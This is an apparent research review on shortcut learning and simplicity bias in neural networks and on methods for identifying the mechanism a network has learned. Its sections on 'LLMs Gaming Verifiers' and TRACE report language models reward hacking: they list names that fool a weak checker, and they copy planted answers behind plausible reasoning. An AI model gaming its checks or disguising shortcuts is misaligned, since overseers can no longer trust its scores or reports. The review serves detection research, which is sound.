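Researchers often explain what networks learn by simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. They first used it to explain why networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature is simple if one threshold separates the two classes. In a more complex feature, the classes might alternate along a line in seven bands, which takes six thresholds to separate. In experiments using this measure, when both kinds of feature predicted the answer perfectly, networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features didn't change the networks' predictions, although the same networks could learn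 those features once the simple one was removed.

The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. In one dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the answers, while each seven-band feature could predict all of them. The networks ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on new examples. They got over 98% of the training examples right, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a related problem in transformers, whose simplicity bias can keep them from learning the true function when the training data are noisy.

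The amount of data can change which solution this bias favours. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. A rule p has the total cost

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.05 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,200 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper up to 20,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper beyond that.

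More data can also worsen generalisation in this account, because it can justify learning a complicated cue that holds only in the training environments. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and watermarks that the networks could memorise. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted.

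Sorting is a harder test for simplicity bias. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so D(p) is close to zero for each, and networks should always learn the one with the shorter description, regardless of the amount of data. If using fewer attention layers counts as simpler, that is the one-stage solution. But 26% of networks learned the other one, and a small change in the starting weights raised that share to 100%.

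One can defend simplicity bias by measuring simplicity by the size of a network's weights. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a wide network can tell neighbouring numbers apart with small weights, which are easy to reach when training starts from small weights, whereas a narrow network needs larger ones. The one-stage solution may therefore not be the simpler one in a narrow network. This would fit the effect of width, but it makes simplicity bias much less useful for prediction unless researchers choose the measure before they see the results. Simplicity also doesn't predict which solution generalises better, since the one-stage solution does worse at sorting but better at finding the minimum.

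### Following the operations or ignoring their order

The scale of a network's initial weights can also determine how it handles a case deliberately left out of its training data. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used four symbols that stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each input applied two symbols in order to a number, which gave 16 possible ordered pairs. The training answers were correct for 14 pairs. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", the training answer was always the number minus 6 instead of minus 10. The remaining pair, "subtract 8, then subtract 2", never appeared in training.

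For the missing pair, networks with small starting weights subtracted 10, as expected of a network that has learned the four operations and one exception. Networks with larger starting weights subtracted 6, as expected of one that has learned to ignore the order of the symbols. With still larger starting weights, deep networks did poorly even on new numbers with familiar pairs. Language models with the GPT-2 architecture showed the same trend.

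The training data don't rule out either answer. Adding and subtracting in a different order gives the same result, so every pair that appeared in both orders had the same answer both times. Training therefore contains no counterexample to the rule that order doesn't matter, but it does contain one to the rule that each symbol has a fixed meaning. This is a case of underspecification, and the starting weights determine which answer the network gives.

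### The clock and the pizza

An older example of different mechanisms from the same data has become less convincing. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and described two methods, both of which place the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, they work as follows for 10 + 3:

- The clock method adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn. That is 1 o'clock.
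- The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. It lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle again gives 30°.

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 33% of sums, while the complete network was right for all of them.

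Zhong and colleagues kept the training set fixed and varied how strongly attention could depend on the input. Stronger attention led to the clock method and weaker attention to the pizza method, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock method. Both kinds of network in this comparison were fully accurate, so the result concerns a choice between two correct methods rather than between a shortcut and an algorithm.

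Later work disputes that there were two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed whole groups of neurons together in hundreds of trained networks. They found that both architectures combined the two numbers in nearly the same way, by adding their positions on the circle as the pizza method does. So did a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found that networks with low-level differences share a method, in which each circle narrows down the answer and the network combines the results.

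Whether two networks have the same mechanism thus depends partly on how detailed the comparison is. The sorting networks are better evidence that training data alone don't determine the mechanism, because the same ablation affects them differently and they give different answers on long lists.

### Grammar rules that vary from run to run

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, varying both the training data and the starting weights. For example, "The dog can chase the cat that can't swim" becomes "Can the dog chase the cat that can't swim?" A model can get this answer by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "The dog that can't swim can run", moving the main clause's auxiliary correctly gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?", but moving the first auxiliary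 gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?"

None of the training questions distinguished the two rules. The training data also included statements that the network only had to repeat. Qin and colleagues varied the grammar of these statements. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "that can't swim" in the second example. To predict the words of such a sentence, a network has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject.

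All the networks correctly answered new questions of the same kind as those in training. None of 50 networks learned the main-clause rule when the training data contained no statements with a clause in the middle, but most networks learned it when all the statements were of that kind. Results were less consistent when the training data mixed the two kinds of statement. Some networks settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on questions where the rules disagree. Others kept switching during training, so their final rule depended on when training stopped. Too little variety in sentence structure also kept networks from settling on either rule.

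Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the experiment with 80 networks per mixture. When 10% of the statements had a clause in the middle, some networks scored 0% on the test questions and others scored between 80% and 100%. A larger share of these statements made networks more likely to learn the main-clause rule, but a few still learned the first-verb rule when the share was 100%. Hardly any network scores close to the average, so reporting only the average would hide this split.

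### Fixing the outcome or changing its probability

The claim that data decide the mechanism can mean that a given training set always produces the same mechanism. That is false in the sorting experiments and the grammar mixtures. It is roughly true at the extremes, such as the grammar data without any clauses in the middle, though even there a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

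The evidence better fits the weaker claim that the data change the probability of each mechanism, for a given architecture and method of setting the starting weights. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after they reset its last layers at random and continued training. When 5% of the data were multiple-choice questions, most of the 80 copies failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all used the format. A model three times as large used it reliably with 10%, so model size can affect whether the same data leave the outcome to chance.

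This also explains how theorems about data can be correct even if chance affects which mechanism a network learns. With random starting weights and random batches, a sharp threshold like the one in Kawata and colleagues' work may turn into a range of data mixtures in which some training runs learn the shortcut and others learn the algorithm.

Researchers therefore need many runs to compare training sets. Suppose two training sets each produce the algorithmic solution half the time. If researchers train one network on each, there is a 25% chance that only the second network learns the algorithm, which would look like an effect of the data. With 20 runs on each set, it would almost never happen by chance that every network trained on the second set learned the algorithm and none trained on the first did.

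## How to tell which mechanism a network has learned

A high score on ordinary test data shows that a network has learned a rule that works on that kind of data, but not which rule. Suppose a shortcut and an algorithm give different answers on one input in 1,000. A random test of 1,000 inputs then has a 37% chance of containing no such input (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs, and even then one or two extra errors can look like noise. In some tasks no random test is large enough. For example, random lists almost never contain the long runs of consecutive numbers that expose one-stage sorting networks.

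Researchers therefore use more targeted tests. Some need only the network's answers, some need its written reasoning, and some need access to its internal values.

### Inputs on which the rules disagree

A conflict test uses inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers. The two triangles and the six-node path from the start of this report are a conflict test for link counting and path finding.

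The test is more informative if the shortcut predicts one particular wrong answer. For example, Kawata and colleagues counted how often their copying networks output the middle token. In Lin and colleagues' arithmetic modulo 23, a network that was guessing would give the answer from chaining the numbers together about once in 23 attempts. Giving that answer often would therefore be strong evidence of chaining.

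Passing a conflict test rules out only the rival mechanism that the test was built to detect. For example, a network that answers yes only if two nodes are directly linked gets all 15 pairs right in the two triangles but only 5 of 15 on the six-node path. Someone who tested it only on the triangles would wrongly conclude that it finds paths.

### Renaming the trains

An invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the correct answer, then checks whether the network's answer changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. In the six-node path, for instance, we can add a link from the first node to the third and another from the fourth to the sixth. The two ends are still connected, but the product of their link counts rises from 1 to 4, so a link-counting network changes its answer from no to yes.

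In April 2026, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, introduced an invariance test for language models called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. The model reads facts about some trains and has to write a logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. There are two kinds of answer:

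- The intended rule: a train goes east if it has a red car.
- The shortcut: train0 goes east, and train1 goes west.

A checker that only compares the answer with the directions of the given trains accepts both the red-car rule and the list. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks the same answer again on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The red-car rule still works, while the list fails because it uses the old names. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

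Some shortcuts are harder to spot by eye. One answer from GPT-5 looked like a general rule, but its condition was that the train had one of several cars listed by name. Renaming the cars exposes this shortcut too.

Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 families, the open OLMo 3 models and Mistral's Ministral 3 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Across all models, they report 40 shortcuts at the ten easier levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. (The totals from their detailed table are one higher for each half.) GPT-5 nano produced 368 of them.

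The table shows results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score a checker without the renaming test would have reported.

| Model | Solved with a valid rule | Shortcuts | Score without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
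| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5 nano would have come first on these tasks, far ahead of GPT-5. With extra reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts but also many more valid rules.

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the other models produced any. The comparison supports this only weakly, because OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were trained with RLVR and produced no shortcuts either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo-3 32B, produced 13 shortcuts.

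Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on these tasks for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in whether the checker that gave the reward used the original names or the renamed copy. In the run rewarded by the original checker, the model's scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score under the original checker kept rising while its score under the renamed one levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the result is easy to explain, since a list of names gets no reward from the renamed checker.

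Renaming detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A link-counting network would pass a renaming test on every graph, because renumbering the nodes doesn't change how many links they have. A rule about trains that fits the given examples by coincidence would also pass, because it still fits them after the renaming. An invariance test has to change the cue that the shortcut uses, so whoever designs the test needs some idea of what that cue might be.

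### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needs

Shortcuts usually take less work than the intended method. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this to detect reward hacking in models that write out their reasoning. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at different points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under this curve. The score is about 0.1 if a model needs 90% of its reasoning to give a rewarded answer, and about 0.9 if it needs only 10%, in which case most of the reasoning was probably unnecessary for the answer.

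To test the method, the researchers planted loopholes in the training data. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before each question, disguised as a problem number. Models from the Qwen2.5 family learned to copy it while still writing solutions that looked plausible. They confirmed the copying with a conflict test, in which the researchers replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

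TRACE achieved higher F1 scores than a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. An F1 score is close to 1 only if a detector catches most of the cheating and rarely flags honest answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the mathematics loophole, TRACE came close to 1, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. For a similar loophole in programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1.

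A model can answer early without cheating, either because the problem is easy or because it has formed a habit of writing more than it needs. Wang and colleagues therefore flag an answer only if its TRACE score is above the model's average score before training, which works only if the model wasn't already using the loophole then. The method also doesn't suit questions that a model can answer or guess without reasoning, such as multiple-choice questions, and it can't be applied to a model that skips the reasoning, as one of theirs did. They expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hide the shortcut.

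### Reading, removing and replacing internal values

The networks in most of this report's experiments don't write out their reasoning, so researchers have to look inside them. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might find link counts inside a network that decides connectivity by following paths, because link counts are easy to compute from the table of links. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out this limitation of probes and recommends changing the internal values and observing the effect on the output.

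Ablation removes a component to see what depends on it, as when Gatmiry and colleagues disabled the second attention layer of their sorting networks. There are three common ways to do it:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets the output to its average over many inputs.
- Resampling ablation uses the output that the component had on another, randomly chosen input.

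The value used to replace a component's output can change the result of an ablation. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, and later layers rely on that constant. Zero ablation breaks the network, even though the component carries no information about the input. Mean ablation correctly has no effect, because it leaves the output at 5. But if another component always outputs either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, a value the later layers have never received, and their response to it is unpredictable. Resampling avoids both problems because it uses only values the component produces.

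Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may do the same job. If two components are duplicates, removing either one alone might change nothing, even though removing both would break the network.

Activation patching gives more specific information, because it replaces a value with one from a chosen input. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to find the parts of language models that do arithmetic. One of their examples is 226 − 68, for which the answer is 158. They first ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its internal values. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with the stored value, and checked whether the answer moved from 158 towards 38. The size of the effect is

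E = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

where P is the probability of an answer before the replacement and P* the probability afterwards. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.05, then E is ½ × (4 + 2) = 3.

### Testing a complete explanation

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of the whole network by making many replacements at once. Patching one component at a time doesn't show how well such an explanation works.

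Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a network works by replacing the outputs of its components in ways that shouldn't affect performance if the explanation is right. Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to tell whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two results, and nothing else matters. If that is right, A should do the same thing for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both, so the test can replace A's output on one input with its output on the other. It can replace the output of any component that supposedly doesn't matter with that component's output on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation permits, working back from the output to the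 input, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. In the proposed explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The first check alone would be a global shortcut, since it accepts sequences like "())(()". The full explanation preserved 72% of the network's performance, and less detailed versions preserved 84% and 88%, so the explanation was roughly right but incomplete.

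The standard account of induction heads did worse on the test, preserving only 35% of a two-layer language model's performance on text where induction is often useful. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers made several additions to the account, such as allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Causal scrubbing can't show which of two features a component detects if they always occur together in the test data, because the two explanations permit the same replacements. This weakness matters especially for shortcuts. On random graphs, where link counts and connectivity are strongly correlated, a wrong explanation could get a good score. Researchers who look inside a network therefore still need inputs on which the candidate rules disagree.

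Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative, in that it helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that existing explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had done quite well on the test.

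### Reconstructing a search step by step

Causal scrubbing starts from a finished explanation. Saparov and colleagues worked in the other direction with their graph-search networks and reconstructed the computation for one input at a time:

1. Run the network on a graph and record its internal values, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight that feeds the final token to zero, and then to a large value. Mark the weight as important if either change clearly lowers the score of the network's answer.
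3. Do the same in the earlier layers. Mark a weight as important if changing it affects the answer or one of the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, find out which parts of the input it depends on. To do this, replace each node number in turn with an unused one, remove the position information from each token in turn, and see which changes affect the match between the two tokens involved.
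5. Starting from the first layer, connect the operations whose inputs earlier operations could have supplied, and discard any that have no route to the output.

The result is a diagram of what information each token passed to which other tokens. In networks trained on balanced graphs, Saparov and colleagues used these diagrams to identify a method they call path merging. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, copying node 3's set into node 1's adds node 5. This happens for all tokens at once, so the distance covered can double with each layer. The network can also work backwards and store the nodes from which each node can be reached.

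Saparov and colleagues examined 2,000 graphs, 100 for each lookahead. They counted path merging as explaining an example only if an unbroken series of merges, running from the first layer to the final token, carried every node on the path. Path merging explained almost all the examples. The procedure found no path merging in an untrained network, so it doesn't find it everywhere.

The diagrams also help explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on much longer ones. It often didn't merge the largest sets available. Training didn't require it to, because it had more layers than it needed for its training examples.

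This procedure also has limits. Saparov and colleagues discarded operations that fitted neither path merging nor simple copying from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and they note that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some examples. They used the procedure only on small networks because the number of times the network must be run grows with the square of the input length. Ye and colleagues' weight analysis doesn't require running the network on individual inputs, but it depends on the symmetry between nodes.

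### Arithmetic with many small rules

An internal analysis of a large language model may find no single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models that are several generations old (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). In Llama3-8B, patching identified a set of components that preserved 96% of the model's performance on short arithmetic problems when mean ablation removed everything else. The answer first became readable about halfway through the model, in the small networks that follow attention. In those networks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. A neuron here is a single internal value that raises or lowers the scores of certain outputs when it is active.

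Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to even numbers, particular digits or two equal inputs. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron might make results from 150 to 180 more likely, another results that end in 8, and a third results below 160. All three make 158 more likely, though none determines the answer alone.

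Two ablation experiments tested this account. In the first, removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that matched the type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Much of the accuracy remained because each problem matches several types. In the second, the researchers removed neurons from all the types that matched a particular problem, and accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions from early in training.

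In this report's terms, the collection is neither a clear shortcut nor an algorithmic solution. Enough rules about ranges and final digits could in principle identify every answer correctly, but these models still made mistakes. The mistakes didn't come from a lack of rules, since the problems Llama3-8B got wrong matched more of the neurons, on average, than the problems it got right. But on the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This looks more like a correct method with imprecise parts than like link counting.

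Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied largely the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines each number's position along a line with its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then add two numbers by combining their positions, in a version of the clock method. To test this in GPT-J, the researchers patched in a helix fitted to the internal values instead of the values themselves. This raised the score of the correct sum by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real values and 3.1 for a fitted polynomial curve.

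The two accounts may partly describe the same computation at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 follows a cycle of length 10, so one analysis could classify it as a heuristic and the other as part of a clock. But GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, so it can't have been carrying out the clock method exactly. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

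Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) later tested whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, they gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the values of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the values of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

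Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a mechanism and that the failures come from how strongly its neurons are active. But these neurons are in layers where the answer is already forming, so the patch may only copy the finished answer from one run to the other. That would show that the neurons hold the answer in every format, but not that they compute it in the same way. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same types in all three formats, though the types overlapped considerably.

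### Explanations that cover only some inputs

All three studies of arithmetic looked for the mechanism using problems that the models answered correctly. This reduces noise, but the resulting explanation may not apply to problems the models get wrong.

An explanation can be incomplete even for a network that makes no mistakes. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers perfectly. One possible explanation is that it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. If so, patching the supposed intermediate sum from a run on 4 + 5 + 1 into a run on 1 + 2 + 3 should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The share of patches with the predicted effect measures how faithful the explanation is. In the middle layers, every informative explanation was only partly faithful.

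A faithfulness score such as 70% is hard to interpret, because the explanation could be right for most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore use different explanations for different inputs, and assign an empty explanation, which specifies no intermediate steps, to the rest. The empty explanation is always perfectly faithful, so a high score means little unless we also know what share of inputs the informative explanations cover.

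In a second task, on the logic of "and", "or" and "not", each individual explanation covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination of explanations covered 88%. With a threshold of 80% faithfulness, every explanation covered all the inputs, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between them.

### Several mechanisms at once

A network can also use several mechanisms on the same input. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports a case found by combining patching with a conflict test. A language model reads a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then answers a question about what Tim loves. Earlier studies with short lists had suggested that models find the right entry by its position.

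The researchers ran the model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They then patched an internal value from this run into the first one. Each possible mechanism predicts a different answer:

| What the patched value contains | Answer to the original question after patching |
|---|---|
| The position of the entry (second) | jam |
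| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

When the list had 20 entries, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the model relied more on the name and the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For one of the smallest, they also built formulas to predict the probability of each possible answer after patching. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of a formula that combined all three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all answers as equally likely.

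The earlier studies' conclusion about position was right for the short lists they used. A test on small inputs can therefore identify one mechanism correctly but miss others that take over on larger inputs.

### Shortcuts nobody thought to test for

Conflict tests, invariance tests and causal scrubbing all require someone to propose a mechanism first, but TRACE needs less guidance. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put the disguised answers in only about a quarter of the mathematics problems. After training, they divided the model's responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. It correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. When they instead grouped the responses by the judgement of a model that had read the reasoning, the comparison did not reveal the loophole. Wang and colleagues warn that loopholes in real data may be subtler.

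If a network doesn't write out its reasoning, researchers can test it on valid inputs from a different source and look for a pattern in its errors, as Zhang and colleagues did with BERT on logic problems. They don't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but the test can reveal it only if the cue no longer predicts the answer in the new inputs.

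## What shortcuts do when the inputs change

A shortcut's error rate on a new set of inputs is the share of those inputs on which its answer differs from the correct one. If a change in the inputs leaves this share the same, the error rate won't reveal that the network is using a shortcut, however unfamiliar the new inputs look.

Link counting can be very accurate on large random graphs. Doubling the number of nodes while keeping the average number of links per node the same hardly changes its accuracy, so a test on larger graphs would make the rule appear to generalise. Yet it fails on a graph of only six nodes that form two separate triangles.

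The table sorts distribution shifts by what they alter.

| What changes | Shortcuts it tends to expose | Shortcuts it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Length or number of steps | Rules tied to fixed positions, methods with a limited reach | Summary statistics that still predict the answer in larger inputs |
| Structure, at the same size | Global shortcuts such as link counting | Methods that work only up to the trained length |
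| The link between a side statistic and the answer | Rules that use that statistic | Rules that use a different one |
| The combination of known parts | Stored answers to particular combinations | Recognition of a familiar overall function in a new combination |

One change often alters several of these at once. For example, longer lists drawn from the same range also contain numbers that are closer together, and one-stage sorting networks get close numbers wrong. Ye and colleagues' networks failed on chains and cliques that had no more nodes than the training graphs, so the cause was the graphs' structure rather than their size.

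### A clue that survives one shift but not another

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a collection of about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising the publisher, without judging whether the article is true.

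Some of the clues are crude, such as the topic label, which alone gives a perfect score because real and fake articles share no labels. Verma discarded the labels, then removed the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles. A simple classifier that adds up weights for words and word pairs still had an F1 score of 0.98, down from 0.99. With the 1,000 most telling words deleted, it still scored 0.93. The remaining clues came from house style and were spread over many words. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to fake ones.

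Verma then compared a linear model of this kind with DistilBERT, a transformer with about 66 million parameters, on three kinds of test articles. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Test articles | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates than in training | 0.9964 | 0.9999 |
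| Different topics from those in training | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |

Testing on later articles, a common way to make a test more realistic, barely exposed the shortcut because the publishers kept their house styles. Changing the topic exposed it, and DistilBERT lost 2.5 times as much average precision as the linear model. Verma repeated DistilBERT's training with five random seeds, and even the best run stayed below the linear model. With its usual cutoff, DistilBERT labelled about 77% of the real articles fake, compared with about 5% for the linear model. The usual check before deployment, testing on held-out articles from the training topics, did not reveal this problem because DistilBERT scored above 0.999 on them.

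Reuters also wrote the real articles in the topic test, so part of the source clue still worked. The clue disappeared completely when Verma tested the models on LIAR, a set of political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models ranked a false statement as more likely to be fake than a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, and all were less accurate than always answering "real". The statements are also far shorter than the articles, which may account for some of the failure.

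### Why greater capacity sharpened the shortcut

Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the training data has both true and false articles. A rule about truth and a rule about publishers would fit such data equally well, and the publisher is much easier to recognise. Extra capacity lets the network describe the publishers more exactly, but training on these data still doesn't favour the rule about truth.

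A model that learns a more exact description of its training data can be more fragile when the topic changes. All the real training articles in the topic test were Reuters reports on politics. A model that learns to recognise exactly that kind of text may label Reuters reports on world news fake, while a cruder model that relies on general news-agency style accepts them. This would fit DistilBERT's tendency to label real articles fake, although Verma did not examine what the network had learned.

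The two models differed in more than capacity, however. DistilBERT had already been trained on other text, and it saw punctuation and digits, which Verma removed for the linear model. Verma argues that this favoured the transformer. But punctuation is part of house style, so it may also have strengthened the shortcut.

Greater capacity can have the opposite effect when the training data include counterexamples, which the news collection lacks. In the work on data imbalance described earlier, larger networks could stop relying on a misleading cue that one-layer networks kept using.

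### Digits learned in an unexpected order

Changing the structure of the inputs can also reveal that a network has learned skills without combining them properly. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked when small transformers learning arithmetic became reliable at each part of a task.

In one task, the networks added four numbers between 0 and 999. People start with the units, because each column can carry into the next one to the left. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when they had to write the answer starting with the units. When they multiplied a long number by a single digit, they learned the units digit early and the other digits from highest to lowest.

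Zhao and colleagues explain this by how well each input digit predicts the answer. A number in the 900s makes a large sum more likely, so its first digit helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer. The units digit of one number doesn't help to predict the last digit of the answer at first, because the other three numbers are random. That units digit becomes useful once the network can compute the carry from the units column. If the carry is 0, the four units digits add up to less than 10, so if one of them is 7, the answer ends in 7, 8 or 9.

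To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed close to chance, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when the answers were correct but the loss excluded the thousands digit. Learning the lower digits therefore seems to depend on learning the highest one first.

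A network could learn the digits in an unusual order and still end up adding correctly, so the order itself is not a shortcut. It becomes harmful when half-learned skills interfere with each other. Networks trained to compare two four-digit numbers first learned to compare the thousands digits. When they then began to learn to recognize equal numbers, they got temporarily worse at pairs such as 5293 and 4293, because they associated three matching digits with equality.

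In sorting, the interference lasted. The networks sometimes mixed the digits of two numbers in the list and wrote numbers that were not in it, such as 6582 and 6689 in place of 6589 and 6682. Zhao and colleagues tested this with lists such as 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, where sorting the middle two numbers by their hundreds digits gives the opposite order from sorting them by their units digits. The networks made mixing errors on 6.6% of these lists, compared with 3.6% of lists such as 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, where both digits give the same order. On ordinary test lists, the total error rate was 1.7%.

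Larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and a pretrained model with a billion parameters still learned addition from the highest digit down. Training on written intermediate steps changed the order of learning but did not produce the order people use. Zhao and colleagues also lengthened 50 grade-school word problems by one to six clauses, each adding a term to the final sum. All ten open language models they tested did worse with more clauses, often because they left out a term or counted one twice. These mistakes resemble the mixing errors but may have a different cause.

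### Sorting before the algorithm has finished

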